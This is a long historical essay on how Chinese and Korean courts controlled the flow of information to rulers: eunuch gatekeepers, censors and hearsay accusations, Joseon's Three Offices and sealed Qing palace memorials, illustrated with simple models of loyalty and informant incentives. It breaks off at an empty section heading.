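After the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, the regular offices were too slow to send military orders, so Tang emperors bypassed them and used palace eunuchs as messengers to the regional commanders. Niu describes how these messengers became Commissioners for Privy Affairs, who decided which memorials the emperor saw first and which could wait. The commissioners could influence policy without forging anything. For example, if they delayed a report of famine, the emperor might approve a military campaign without knowing about the famine.

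Control of the queue only partly explains the power of Tang eunuchs, though. By the end of the eighth century they also commanded the main palace army, and in the ninth they murdered emperors and picked successors. It is hard to say how much power the commissioners would have gained from handling the paperwork alone.

The Ming eunuch Liu Jin had no comparable army. He served the Zhengde Emperor, who came to the throne in 1505 at thirteen. The *History of the Ming*, which Qing scholars completed in 1739, reports that Liu regularly brought up business while the emperor was amusing himself. The emperor would wave him away and ask what he employed Liu for. Liu then stopped consulting him. He took memorials home and decided the replies with his brother-in-law and another associate, and a friendly grand secretary polished the prose. Officials learned to send a "red" copy of each memorial to Liu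 before they submitted the "white" one to the Office of Transmission. Because memorials still went through the Office, its registers would have looked normal.

In 1510 an imperial prince rebelled, citing Liu's abuses. The court sent an army supervised by Zhang Yong, a eunuch who disliked Liu. When Zhang came back, he handed the prince's charges to the emperor in person at a banquet, and the emperor had Liu executed. The charges reached the emperor because Zhang had the same access to him as Liu did.

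Wei Zhongxian could not read, which should have kept him out of the Directorate of Ceremonial, but he got in through Madam Ke, the Tianqi Emperor's former wet nurse. The emperor had taken the throne in 1620 at fourteen, and he loved carpentry. According to the *History of the Ming*, Wei and his friends brought him papers when he was busy with his tools, and he told them that he knew all about it and that they should do their best. Wei also ran the Eastern Depot, the secret police directed by eunuchs, so he could punish people who tried to bypass him.

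In 1624 a censor submitted a memorial accusing Wei of twenty-four crimes. The emperor told Wang Tiqian, another Directorate eunuch and an ally of Wei's, to read it to him. Wang left out the most damaging passages, and the emperor dismissed the charges. The Office of Transmission, the register and the copies had all worked, since the full text was in the room with the emperor. Wei kept his position until 1627, when the emperor died and his brother, the Chongzhen Emperor, exiled Wei, who hanged himself on the way.

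### Why emperors kept choosing attendants

Every educated person at the Ming court knew the story of the deer, and the founder had put his warning about eunuchs on an iron plate. His successors still relied on them, for sensible reasons.

A minister who displeased the emperor could still have land, relatives, former students and a reputation among other scholars. A eunuch usually had only his place in the palace. He could have no further children, so he was less likely to build up a dynasty of his own. He was also in the palace all the time, unlike the grand secretaries. When the Chenghua Emperor finally met his grand secretaries in 1471, one of them, Wan An, cut the discussion short by knocking his head on the floor and shouting "Long live the emperor". The emperor did not summon them again, and the palace eunuchs mocked them for complaining that they never saw him and then only cheering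 when they did.

Eunuchs could have relatives with political ambitions, which weakens the argument about families. Sima Qian writes that Zhao Gao's brother and son-in-law helped to bring down the Second Emperor, though some historians doubt that Zhao was a eunuch. Wei Zhongxian's nephew became a duke. In 1461 Cao Qin, the adopted son of a leading Ming eunuch, attacked the palace gates to try to seize power. The *History of the Ming* reports that he had asked a follower whether anyone from a eunuch's family had ever become emperor. The follower named Cao Cao, whose father was a eunuch's adopted son and whose son founded a dynasty in 220.

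In "Dictators and Their Viziers", the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offer another reason why a ruler might prefer a dependent servant, even one who is bad at the job. They model a ruler who needs an adviser to judge threats. An adviser who is good at this can also tell which plots against the ruler are likely to succeed, and are therefore worth joining.

For example, suppose that one plot in four is strong and succeeds 80 percent of the time if the adviser joins it, while the others succeed 10 percent of the time. The adviser gains 100 if he joins a plot that succeeds and loses 100 if he joins one that fails. If he cannot tell the plots apart, a plot he joins has a 27.5 percent chance of success on average. He would lose 45 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. An adviser who can tell them apart refuses the weak plots but gains 60 on average by joining a strong one. If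 both advisers are equally selfish, the one who understands less is less likely to betray the ruler, but he also gives worse advice. Because of this trade-off, Egorov and Sonin expect weak and vulnerable rulers in particular to settle for mediocre but loyal subordinates.

One of the two calls this a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is no use for precise forecasts. It fits the Chinese cases only in part. Wei was illiterate despite being in charge of documents, but the model defines competence as skill at judging who will win, and Wei, who controlled the secret police, was probably better at that than most ministers. The Zhengde and Tianqi emperors also probably did not weigh loyalty against ability at all, since they were boys who trusted the people they had grown up with.

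A later model, in Zakharov's (2016) *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, explains the reliance on eunuchs better. It links how loyal a subordinate chooses to be with his prospects outside the ruler's service. A Ming eunuch's prospects outside the palace were miserable. The political scientist Gehlbach describes work in progress on a ruler whose right-hand man can attempt a coup to replace him. A eunuch could hardly take the throne himself, though Cao Qin, a eunuch's son, evidently thought that he might.

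The Tang murders show a flaw in this reasoning, because a eunuch needed an emperor but not necessarily the current one. Tang eunuchs who commanded troops could kill one member of the ruling family, enthrone another and keep their jobs. Ming eunuchs had much less military power of their own and were, in practice, safer for their emperors.

In all these models, loyalty means not helping to overthrow the ruler, so a loyal servant can still deceive him every day. Liu Jin's enemies accused him of planning to kill the emperor, but they found their evidence, including daggers hidden in fans, only after his arrest. If they were wrong about the plot, the emperor had chosen a man who did not threaten his throne but still kept him ignorant of much of his own government.

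### Where the hostile accounts hold up

Modern historians such as Shih-shan Henry Tsai have objected that the scholar-officials who wrote most of these accounts turned their rivals, the eunuchs, into stock villains. The similarities between the stories give some reason for suspicion. Liu Jin interrupts an emperor at play, and a century later Wei Zhongxian interrupts an emperor at his carpentry. Sima Qian describes a similar scene, in which Zhao Gao gets a rival minister into trouble by telling him to call whenever the emperor is enjoying himself. Gatekeepers may have kept rediscovering the same effective trick, or historians may have been following a conventional story about wicked eunuchs.

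The revisionists also argue that eunuchs did a necessary job. An emperor who saw only the secretaries' drafts would have been at their mercy. A eunuch who read the drafts and had no ties to the ministries could tell him when a proposal mainly served the people who wrote it. The Jiajing Emperor, who reigned from 1521 to 1567, controlled his eunuchs tightly, but the grand secretary Yan Song still became a notorious gatekeeper. Yan dominated the court for most of two decades with the help of a son who wrote many of his drafts. Curbing the eunuchs had left more of the opportunity for abuse to the secretaries.

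Still, eunuchs could check the secretaries only while the two sides were at odds. From 1572 to 1582, Zhang Juzheng drafted the replies and his ally Feng Bao ran the Directorate of Ceremonial, so together they controlled both the drafts and the red-ink approvals. By most accounts they governed well, and the treasury filled up. But the Wanli Emperor, who was nine years old at the start, had no independent way to check how well they governed. When he turned against Zhang after Zhang died, he relied on what Zhang's enemies told him.

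The conversations and motives in the hostile accounts are the least reliable part, since nobody could have checked what an emperor said while doing carpentry. The outline of the procedure is much better supported, because even Liu Ruoyu, who had every reason to defend his colleagues, agrees that eunuchs wrote most of the approvals in red. The stories of how Liu Jin and Wei fell are also fairly credible, because the scholar-officials who told them would have preferred to report that a brave memorial had persuaded the emperor. They recorded instead that a rival eunuch, Zhang Yong, brought down Liu, though they credited an official with persuading him to do it, and that Wei survived until his emperor died.

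The familiar claim that eunuchs ruined the dynasty is harder to defend. *Studies of Directorate of Ceremonial in the Late Ming Dynasty* lists eunuch interference among the main reasons for the Ming's fall. But the dynasty lasted seventeen years after Wei's death, and famine, rebellion and war with the Manchus would have strained any government, however well informed.

### How the early Qing curbed eunuchs

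The Qing took Beijing in 1644 and inherited many of its palace eunuchs. In the 1650s the Shunzhi Emperor reorganised the eunuch agencies into the Thirteen Yamens, or offices. *The Inner Court Routes in Document Administration during the Late Ming* (Ma, 2025) describes these as eunuch institutions under the supervision of Manchu officials, who held the seals. In 1655 the emperor put up an iron tablet that threatened eunuchs with death if they meddled in government.

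The Ming founder's iron plate had not stopped anyone, and there is little reason to think the new one would have done better alone. After the Shunzhi Emperor died in 1661, the regents for his young son, the Kangxi Emperor, went further. They abolished the Thirteen Yamens and put the Imperial Household Department in charge of running the palace. Its staff were mainly bondservants, who belonged to hereditary servant families of the ruling house. Eunuchs still served in the palace, but under officials who were not eunuchs, and they no longer had a directorate that wrote rescripts. To enforce the founder's ban, a Ming emperor would first have had to find other people to do the eunuchs' paperwork, as the Qing had done.

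The emperor still needed people to carry papers in and out. According to Ma, ministers of the imperial household and imperial guards took on this role from the Shunzhi reign onwards, relaying memorials and edicts and acting as the emperor's agents outside the palace. Like the eunuchs, they had constant access to the emperor, and they owed him their positions. Unlike most eunuchs, many of them also came from powerful families. Later emperors used sealed memorials and the Grand Council to reduce their dependence on such go-betweens.

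The practice of drafting replies for the emperor continued after the eunuch directorates were gone. Harvard's *Routine-system memorial QL 34.5.25* describes a memorial of 1769 on which the red rescript is still the authorised version of a Grand Secretariat draft. The official submitted the memorial in two copies and the ministry in Beijing made a third, so quietly altering the text would have been difficult. Provincial memorials also ended with a summary by the official who sent them. The last Ming emperor had introduced these summaries in 1628, with a limit of a hundred characters. Harvard advises researchers to start with the summary to decide whether to read the rest. An emperor or secretary in a hurry could have read only the summary, and would then have seen only what the sender had chosen to include.

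## Censors: inspectors outside the chain of command

The Censorate gave the emperor a second account of a province, from someone who did not answer to the officials in charge there or to their superiors. Under the Ming it had about 110 investigating censors in Beijing. Charles Hucker's *The Traditional Chinese Censorate and the New Peking Regime* (1951) also describes a smaller Censorate at Nanjing, the auxiliary capital, which nominally had thirty more investigating censors and had authority only over that city and its surroundings.

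### Low rank and high authority

Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) is the standard study of how censors worked. Guy's *Heard on the Wind* (2021) takes four features of the office from it. Censors had high prestige. They wrote directly to the emperor on any subject they chose. They were fairly young and held low rank. And they were not specialists, since they came from other posts and expected to return to them.

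A Ming investigating censor held the seventh of nine grades, the same as a county magistrate, but he could impeach anyone, including the head of a province's civil administration, who held the second. Guy explains the low rank by a fear that men who rose would come to love their positions more than their principles. A junior man also had less to lose and could make his name with one successful accusation, which gave him a reason to accuse famous people whether or not they were the worst offenders.

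Censors moved between posts, so they understood the work they inspected, but a censor might later serve under a man he had accused. Guy adds vulnerability as a fifth feature, because no rule protected censors from counter-accusations.

Each year the Ming sent some censors out as regional inspectors, usually one to a province. The seventeenth-century scholar Gu Yanwu defended the one-year limit, arguing that an inspector who stayed longer would make friends and stop being feared. But an average province had about 93 counties, so an inspector who visited them all in a year had less than four days for each, including travel. The magistrate he was inspecting had perhaps three years to learn the county, and the clerks had been there all their lives.

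Censors also had a duty to criticise the emperor. Under the Tang, this duty rested on the belief that the emperor was "corrigible" and his officials had to correct him, according to McMullen's *Memorials and Essays* (2012). Earlier dynasties gave the two jobs to different people. According to Taiwan Today's *The Chinese Control Yuan in Historical Perspective* (1954), one office dealt with breaches of the law and another with questions of policy. By the Ming the same men did both. This was awkward because a censor's accusations had no effect without the emperor's goodwill, which he could easily lose by criticising the emperor's conduct.

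### From warrant to verdict

A regional inspector's tour began with a warrant. Academia Sinica's *Detailed Warrant* describes one from late 1652, early in the Qing, which sent the censor Xiang Mi to Jiangxi. The Censorate issued the warrant, an office of supervising secretaries sealed it, and the inspector collected it at the palace's Meridian Gate. Officials at his destination checked its registration number, because an impostor with a forged warrant could have terrorised a province.

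On tour, a Ming inspector reviewed prisoners' cases, checked granaries and heard complaints. He could settle small matters on the spot but had to refer large ones to the emperor.

One of the large ones, in 1427, concerned Gu Xingzu, the Marquis of Zhenyuan. The Ming were fighting a rebellion in Jiaozhi, now northern Vietnam. Gu had troops nearby but stayed where he was while the rebels besieged and took the town of Qiuwen. The Veritable Records entry for 5 August, which Wade translates in *Southeast Asia in the Ming Shi-lu*, gives the other complaints against him. Gu had told the court that he had captured a bandit leader, Wei Wanhuang, and put his head on display, but Wei was still raiding. Gu had also sent officers to extort gold, silver and more than a hundred horses from local chiefs and their people, supposedly for the army.

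Nobody in Beijing could tell that the head belonged to someone else, but an inspector in the region could once he heard about Wei's next raid. After he impeached Gu, the Xuande Emperor ordered the Censorate to arrest and investigate Gu, and told the senior nobles and ministers to suggest a replacement. The inspector had got a lying general removed, but too late for Qiuwen and only temporarily. The *History of the Ming* reports that Gu went to prison and came out about a year later. By 1449 he was on campaign with another emperor.

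Impeachment did not always lead to an arrest. In April of the same year, Wade also records, the regional inspector of Guangxi accused two commanders of dawdling on their way to the war. One had stopped for more than forty days and taken a concubine. The emperor told the Censorate to note the charge and discuss punishment when the troops came back, presumably because he needed the officers. Late in 1426, a general and the regional inspector had both reported a defeat in which an ambush killed three officers and the army lost over 500 native soldiers. Wade shows that the emperor at once demoted two officers to common soldiers for failing to help. Having two accounts may have made it easier to act quickly.

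These cases belong to 1424–1434, the calmer of the two periods that Hucker examined in detail. The accused were soldiers losing a war, and the emperor had good reason to want to know about them. The Censorate did much worse at policing itself. Liu Guan, its chief from 1415 to 1428, took bribes, and according to the *History of the Ming* his censors followed his example. When the emperor asked his grand secretaries who was the most corrupt man at court, one of them named Liu. The emperor sent Liu away to inspect waterways and appointed Gu Zuo to succeed him. Liu's own censors impeached him only after he had been replaced. Gu Zuo soon had twenty censors sent to the north-eastern frontier as clerks, eight demoted and three dismissed. These 31 men made up more than a quarter of the usual number of censors.

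### Supervising secretaries

Investigating censors mostly examined what officials had already done, while the supervising secretaries in Beijing could send back an order before anyone carried it out. The secretaries were as junior as the censors. They too could impeach officials and criticise the emperor, so contemporaries often grouped the two together as "speaking officials".

Supervising secretaries and inspectors missed different things. If an edict waived a county's taxes because of a flood, a supervising secretary could tell whether it contradicted last month's edict, but not whether the river had flooded. An inspector in the county could look at the fields, but the ministry might have waived the taxes by the time he arrived. Under the Ming the two groups also had separate chiefs, so a corrupt censor-in-chief like Liu Guan could not order the supervising secretaries to keep quiet.

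### Accusation on hearsay

Under the Qing, a censor who suspected an official could not investigate the matter himself. Guy explains that the law required him to send the emperor a sealed memorial with the facts and wait for an order. The emperor decided how serious the charge was and could appoint investigators, often three in a serious case, who travelled to the place and reported only on the facts. If he found the official guilty, he asked for advice from the Ministry of Punishments on criminal penalties or from the Ministry of Personnel on fines, demotion or dismissal. He then set the penalty, and often reduced it as a mark of grace.

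This kept a censor with a grudge from collecting his own proof, but it also meant censors had to accuse people before they could be sure. In 1687 the Kangxi Emperor complained that censors were afraid to denounce corruption because they had not personally seen the bribe change hands. He asked whether anyone who took a bribe had ever been willing to admit it. He therefore announced that censors could again accuse people on the basis of *fengwen*, things "heard on the wind".

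Courts between the third and sixth centuries had already encouraged censors to collect street talk and folk songs about the government, and the Song let censors, but nobody else, make accusations without a source. Guy argues that the 1687 edict did not really change the law. Ministers had explained to the emperor in 1679 that a censor could always act on a rumour, with no penalty if it proved true, but that others could impeach him if it proved false. The edict instead changed how likely the emperor seemed to punish a mistake.

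The more a censor stands to lose from a failed accusation, the surer he should be before making it. Suppose he gains *a* if the accusation holds up and loses *c* if it fails. On average, he gains by accusing whenever the chance that it holds up is above *c*/(*a* + *c*). If he stands to gain 100 and lose 900, he should speak only when he is more than 90 percent sure. If the loss falls to 100, the threshold drops to 50 percent, and if it falls to 25, the threshold drops to 20 percent.

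Suppose that 100 of 1,000 officials are corrupt. Seemingly solid proof exists against ten of them and against one honest official, who was framed with forged evidence. Censors hear rumours about 80 of the corrupt officials and 180 of the honest ones.

Censors who wait for proof make 11 accusations, ten of them right, while censors who act on every rumour make 260, of which 80 are right. Acting on rumour finds eight times as many corrupt officials, but only 31 percent of the accusations are true. A censor will therefore repeat such a rumour only if a false charge would hurt him less than about 44 percent as much as a true one would help him.

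Whether the court should want those 260 accusations depends on how many it can investigate. With three investigators for each, it has to make 780 appointments instead of 33. If it can manage only 50 cases and picks them at random, it will expose about 15 corrupt officials and investigate 35 honest ones. That is five more corrupt officials exposed than if it waited for proof, but also 34 more honest ones investigated. People who decide how suspicious an AI agent's behaviour must look before a monitor raises an alarm have to make a similar calculation.

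Guy notes that the court could require censors to name their sources, which made it easier to check charges and discard unreliable informants. But informants who expect to be named may stop talking, and the court then hears fewer true rumours as well as fewer false ones.

Mingzhu, the most powerful of the grand secretaries, argued against the 1687 edict. He said that hearsay had let late Ming factions take revenge on each other and would do so again. He was wrong that the practice had begun in the late Ming, and he had personal reasons to dislike it, but many people at the Qing court shared his view of the late Ming. The emperor had complained in 1679 that censors were hiding private interests behind vague reports. According to Guy, the emperor condemned hearsay when he wanted censors to be quiet and welcomed it when he wanted accusations.

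Miao, Noe and Yan (2024) are more pessimistic in *Coalitions, Retaliation, and Whistleblowing*, concluding that hearsay spread rumours under the Qing and that repeated laws against it had little effect. Perhaps emperors could easily start a wave of accusations but had more trouble stopping one. In 1687, at least, the signal worked within months.

### What happened to Guo Xiu

Early in 1688 a new censor, Guo Xiu, impeached Jin Fu, who ran the Yellow River works, for wasting millions, seizing land and ignoring the emperor's wishes. Ten days later he impeached Mingzhu, accusing him of altering the emperor's spoken orders when writing them up as edicts, selling appointments, and sharing the profits of the river works with Jin. Guo also alleged that Mingzhu took credit with officials for imperial decisions they liked and claimed to have softened those they disliked. A year later Guo accused three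 scholars who read and wrote poetry with the emperor in his private study.

Guo had nearly missed becoming a censor. Guy's later book, *Three Impeachments*, describes the promotion examination of December 1686, which 36 candidates took. The grand secretaries read the papers and gave first place to Liu Kai, who worked in a division of their own office. One of them praised Liu's intelligence, but when the emperor remarked that the handwriting was poor, Mingzhu and a colleague at once agreed that Liu had given up scholarship long ago and that his answers had very little content. Guo was not among the top twenty. He got in because a provincial governor had recommended him and the secretaries dropped two other names.

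Guo charged that Mingzhu controlled both the appointment of censors and their assignment to cases, which would have given him a say in choosing the people who were supposed to watch him. A censor's separate line to the emperor is much less useful if the officials he might report can choose the censor.

Guy thinks Guo's charges were probably accurate, but nobody tested the ones against Mingzhu. According to *Decisions*, a chapter of *Three Impeachments*, the emperor allowed neither an investigation nor a discussion. He answered with a long edict and dismissed Mingzhu. He probably already knew that Mingzhu was corrupt. In one story, a favourite official told him so in 1687, and he asked his calligraphy tutor why nobody had mentioned it before. The tutor replied, "Who wants to die?" If the story is true, Guo's memorial mainly gave the emperor a public reason to act.

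Guo accused six men. One, Jin Fu's private secretary, had no degree to protect him from prison, where he died. The other five were back in office after one to six years, by Guy's reckoning. The emperor needed Jin's knowledge of the river, the support of Manchu nobles like Mingzhu, and the scholars' learning.

Guo fared worse than any of these five. In 1689 a governor who was Mingzhu's protégé reported that Guo came from a family that had resisted the Manchu conquest. This was partly true, because a kinsman had led an armed band. As other complaints also came in, the emperor encouraged Guo to retire, and he spent eleven years out of office.

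In the calculation above, a censor gains when his accusation is true, but Guo's accusations were probably true and he lost by them. When true accusations hurt the censor, being lenient about false ones does not help, because a sensible censor will stay silent even when he is certain. The court then has to rely on men like Guo, who seems to have thought he was doing his duty.

### The Donglin purge

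Mingzhu's warning about factions referred above all to the 1620s, the second period Hucker studied. The Donglin was an academy in the lower Yangtze region whose name came to cover a loose alliance of officials who wanted upright men like themselves in charge. In 1620 and 1621, after the death of an emperor who had disliked them, they seemed to have won. They used the supervision system freely. In 1623 Zhao Nanxing, the censor-in-chief and a Donglin leader, used the regular evaluation of officials in the capital to remove four leading opponents, all former supervising secretaries.

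The following year another Donglin man, Gao Panlong, headed the Censorate. He exposed a censor, Cui Chengxiu, for taking bribes while touring as a regional inspector. This was what a censor-in-chief was supposed to do. But Cui, facing banishment, went by night to the eunuch Wei Zhongxian and begged to become his adopted son. He later gave Wei lists of Donglin supporters.

Also in 1624, Yang Lian, a senior official of the Censorate, submitted the memorial on Wei's twenty-four crimes. A eunuch read it to the Tianqi Emperor but left out the most damning passages. Dozens of officials wrote in support. One of them, Wan Jing, died after a flogging at court. By the end of the year the leading Donglin officials had lost their posts.

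In 1625 Wei's secret police arrested Yang and five others on the charge of taking bribes from a disgraced frontier general. Three of the six, including Yang, had served in the Censorate, and a fourth was a supervising secretary. Interrogators tortured the six for confessions, and all of them died in custody. More arrests followed in 1626, and Gao Panlong drowned himself before the officers reached him.

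Wei could fill the Censorate with his own men and use it against the people he had removed, so he did not need to abolish it. Bribery was the offence censors existed to expose, and it was nearly as hard to disprove as to prove. Anyone who read only the official papers would have seen corrupt officials accused, questioned and found guilty.

The censors' separate line to the emperor did not save them, because it bypassed only the officials they inspected. Inside the palace, the people who handled everyone else's memorials handled theirs too. The Tianqi Emperor could have learned what Yang had to say by reading the memorials himself, or at least by asking for the full text. He did neither, and Yang had no one else to appeal to.

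The cycle continued after Wei's fall in 1627. *Three Impeachments* mentions a censor, Huang Zongchang, who went on to impeach more than a hundred of Wei's followers. When Huang later governed a province, others impeached him, partly in revenge.

### The merger of 1723 and a decade of silence

The early Qing rulers blamed the Ming collapse partly on these quarrels and controlled their censors more tightly. In the early 1660s they stopped sending out regional inspectors. In 1723 the Yongzheng Emperor put the supervising secretaries under the Censorate. Chan (2017) argues in *Corpse Admonition* that the emperor saw the secretaries' office, which Chan calls the Censorial Bureau, as a limit on his own power. Censors kept the right to return an edict that contained mistakes, but they now mainly reported on other officials and did little to restrain the emperor.

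The merger had some merit. Late Ming factions could recruit from two independent groups of accusers, and a single agency was easier to keep in order. But the merger also put the men who checked edicts under the same chiefs as those who checked officials, and all of them depended on an emperor who took criticism badly.

Their information also got worse. Chan writes that most Qing censors learned about local conditions from hearsay in the capital, and that some leaked their reports to colleagues. Ending the regional tours must have increased their reliance on hearsay, since censors who never left Beijing had little else to go on. The hearsay and leaks made censors a poor source on the provinces, and emperors came to prefer the sealed memorials that provincial officials sent directly to them.

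Punishing one critic could silence the rest. In 1799 the Jiaqing Emperor, who had just destroyed his father's corrupt favourite, Heshen, promised to listen to criticism. Hong Liangji, a minor official who was not a censor, wrote a letter demanding punishment for Heshen's whole circle. The emperor, already annoyed by groundless accusations from his censors, had Hong arrested and exiled, then pardoned him within months. Chan cites an analysis by Lin Qian and Ju Hua, who found that no censor spoke up about corrupt officials or political scandals from 1800 to 1810, so the pardon evidently did not reassure them. Anyone who measured corruption by counting impeachments would have underestimated it in those years.

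### Joseon Korea's Three Offices

Korea's Joseon dynasty, which ruled from 1392, adapted the Chinese system and gave its censors more power. The Office of the Inspector-General policed officials, the Office of the Censors-General criticised the king, and the Office of Special Advisors studied the classics and taught them to him. They could hold up appointments and laws, including the king's own decrees. The king normally attended lessons three times a day, and these often turned to current politics. His critics therefore saw him in person, while a Ming emperor could go for years without meeting his grand secretaries.

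Some historians credit the Three Offices with sparing Korea the eunuch abuses common in China. If they are right, eunuchs should have gained power when the offices were suppressed. King Yeonsangun, who reigned from 1494 to 1506, provides a partial test. He killed many of his critics, abolished two of the offices and cut back the third. No Korean eunuch became as powerful as Wei Zhongxian later did in China, and in 1505 the king killed an old eunuch, Kim Cheoseon, for rebuking him. But officials deposed Yeonsangun soon afterwards, so eunuchs had little time to gain power.

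A simpler explanation is that eunuch power under the Joseon, Ming and Qing dynasties depended more on who handled the documents than on how bold the censors were. Joseon kings received documents through a Royal Secretariat staffed by regular officials. The law code of 1485 gave eunuchs 140 posts, mainly for looking after the palace, and none involved writing the king's replies. The Ming had outspoken censors, but eunuchs wrote the emperor's approvals in red, and Wei destroyed the censors. The Qing had much tamer censors, but took the paperwork away from eunuchs and never had a eunuch as powerful as Wei.

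The Three Offices may still have helped, since they would have protested loudly if a king had begun handing his papers to eunuchs. They had less success against other intermediaries. The families of Korean queens, above all the Andong Kim, dominated the court for much of the nineteenth century while all three offices still existed.

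## The sealed private memorial

The Qing palace memorial was a sealed report that went from an official straight to the emperor, who opened it, read it and wrote his answer on it himself. A eunuch therefore had no chance to edit it while reading it aloud, as one had done with Yang Lian's. In the early decades, nobody else needed to know what the official or the emperor had written.

### From the official's desk to the palace and back

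An official with permission to send palace memorials had to write them himself. According to The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential*, not even his private secretaries could see the text. He also left off his seal of office. Harvard University's *Palace Memorial XF 10.9.17* (2021) explains that he was formally writing as the emperor's personal retainer, not as an officeholder.

The sender sealed the memorial in a packet, wrapped it in yellow paper, locked it in a case and wrapped the case in yellow silk. The inner court supplied both the case and the key, according to Google Arts & Culture, so someone who broke into a case on the road could not easily replace it.

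The official then gave the case to a private courier, usually his own bondservant. The courier took it to the Chancery of Memorials, near the gate of the inner palace (Elliott, 2001, *The Manchu-Language Archives of the Qing Dynasty*). A routine memorial had to go through the Office of Transmission and the Grand Secretariat before the emperor could answer it, but a palace memorial skipped both. The attendants who carried the case inside could delay it, but they could not read the memorial without breaking the seal.

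The emperor wrote his reply in red ink at the front, between the lines or at the end, and returned the memorial to its author. Many replies said only "Acknowledged". At the end of 1722, two weeks after taking the throne, the Yongzheng Emperor ordered officials to send back, at the end of each year, every memorial that bore an imperial reply. Academia Sinica's *Palace Memorial* records that he stored them in the Maoqin Palace. Officials could no longer keep secret orders in the emperor's handwriting, and the emperor could compare a governor's latest report with his earlier ones. Elliott dates the start of a real system to this order, because until then the memorials had been an informal exchange of confidences.

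The lock kept others from reading or altering a report on its way to the emperor, but a governor writing in his own hand could still lie. The offices along the way could also no longer notice when his figures contradicted last year's. To catch him, the emperor needed reports from other people in the same place.

### Ermine pelts and secret mines

Historians used to date the first palace memorials to August 1693. That year the Kangxi Emperor asked for confidential news from Li Xu and Cao Yin, bondservants who ran imperial textile factories in Suzhou and Nanjing. They had been adding notes on the weather and prices to letters wishing him good health. Jonathan Spence, who wrote a 1966 study of Cao Yin, thought the practice began by accident and the emperor quickly saw its value. The emperor told the two men it was "absolutely imperative that nobody should know about these memorials."

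Wu's *Communication and Imperial Control in China* (1970) also begins its account in 1693. Wu traced the letters to an old custom in which bannermen, the members of the Manchus' hereditary military organisation, sent greetings to their superiors. Elliott doubts this because most early bannermen could not write and no such letters survive. He thinks it more likely that officials adapted the greetings that Ming officials had sent on the form used for private business.

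Elliott also points to more than a hundred palace memorials in Manchu from before 1693. The earliest possible example, from January 1674, came from the director of the palace storehouses. It lists goods that eunuchs and a page had taken away on the authority of an imperial edict, including eighty white ermine pelts, forty ounces of silver and a copper basin. Elliott wonders why the emperor would have wanted such a list, and is not certain that it counts as a palace memorial. One possible reason is that only the emperor knew which edicts he had issued, so he could have used the list to catch a eunuch who had invented one to take goods.

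Between 1679 and 1682 the emperor exchanged secret messages with Anjuhū, the general at Mukden in Manchuria. He asked Anjuhū to find out quietly whether the region had gold, silver and other metals worth mining. Messengers delivered some of the orders from memory. At first the emperor would not write on one of Anjuhū's memorials because it had no seal, so he sent a separate edict. A few months later he wrote on the memorial itself, which was quicker and bypassed the secretaries who normally drafted edicts.

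In 1689, while the emperor toured the south, the grand secretary Isangga sent him eleven private reports on Beijing. The first told him that the people of Shandong thought he had surpassed the sage kings of legend, and that nobody had started a fire at the lantern festival. The emperor wrote "Acknowledged" on eight of the eleven, which suggests to Elliott that such reports were already routine. The reports also show that privacy did not stop officials from telling the emperor what he would enjoy hearing.

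Elliott concludes that the use of sealed private memorials grew gradually in the 1670s and 1680s among a few Manchus close to the emperor, who used them to learn about his own household and capital as well as the provinces. After 1693 the group grew to include bondservants, Chinese bannermen and the emperor's sons, and ordinary Han Chinese officials joined about ten years later.

The idea of bypassing the usual offices predates the Qing dynasty. Ma describes how officials under the last Ming emperor sent secret memorials that the Office of Transmission did not review and that were not copied to other offices. The emperor could also send his decisions directly, without going through the Six Ministries.

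### How many memorials there were

About 10,000 palace memorials survive from the Kangxi Emperor's 61-year reign, and about 33,000 from the Yongzheng Emperor's 13-year reign. These totals exaggerate the growth in memorials written, because many of the earlier ones disappeared when officials did not yet have to return them. The count has also changed over time. The World of Chinese's *How China's Emperors Encouraged Informers* cites the historian Yang Qiqiao for a Yongzheng total of just over 22,000.

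The catalogues also suggest growth. The main Beijing catalogue of Manchu memorials from the Kangxi reign lists 4,283 memorials by 91 named authors, an average of 47 each. The equivalent catalogue for the Yongzheng reign lists 271 authors, with an average of 13 each. Losses may distort this comparison too, but it fits Academia Sinica's statement that the Yongzheng Emperor extended the privilege to more officials.

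A total of 33,000 memorials comes to about seven a day. The real number was higher, and the emperor also had routine business, but the Ming founder had faced about 200 a day. The private channel suited a hard-working emperor partly because most officials were not allowed to use it.

### What the emperor gained

Palace memorials did not get information to the emperor faster. Elliott notes that the rules allowed four days for processing a routine memorial, and that until at least 1728 routine memorials tended to arrive from the provinces sooner than palace memorials.

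The main advantage of the sealed memorial was secrecy. Between 1705 and 1721 Wang Hongxu, minister of works and later of revenue, sent the Kangxi Emperor at least 52 secret memorials. According to the National Palace Museum's *The Methods of Gift-Giving*, he reported that officials were taking bribes, embezzling public money, covering up for one another and forcing women from the lower Yangtze to travel to Beijing. If Wang had put this in a routine memorial, the men he accused could have heard about it from friends in the copying offices before the emperor decided what to do.

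Secrecy also let the emperor be blunt. In 1723 he told the Manchu garrison general at Jingzhou, "No getting ridiculed by the Chinese." He probably would not have sent that message through an office full of Chinese secretaries. The Manchu language gave him further protection. Officials almost always reported on military campaigns and frontier policy in Manchu alone, and the court did not translate palace memorials as it did routine ones on their way to the emperor. Most Chinese officials therefore could not have read these reports even if they had opened the case.

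The secret network carried orders as well as reports. In 1728 a schoolteacher in Hunan, inspired by the writings of the dead scholar Lü Liuliang, tried to persuade a frontier commander to rebel. ChinaFile's *Un-Chinese Activities*, a review of Spence's book on the case, describes how the emperor used the network to hunt down the conspirators, some of whom lived in very remote places. With secret letters he could instruct governors in several provinces before the suspects heard that anyone was looking for them.

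Beatrice Bartlett, a historian of the Grand Council, has pointed out that private replies also freed the emperor from precedent. If he publicly waived a county's taxes after a moderate flood, the next governor to face one could cite the case. A private reply committed him to much less. But the precedents that limited the emperor also protected his officials from arbitrary treatment, and the supervising secretaries could not object to private replies because they never saw them.

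Finally, an official could not tell who else was writing. In the earlier example, the magistrate no longer gains by lying once the chance of exposure reaches one in ten. Eleven potential informants are enough to reach that level if each independently has a one in a hundred chance of reporting him. He also had a reason to report bad news himself before somebody else did. The emperor could get some of this benefit without reading any extra memorials, because it depended on how many informants the magistrate thought there were.

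### When a second informant helps

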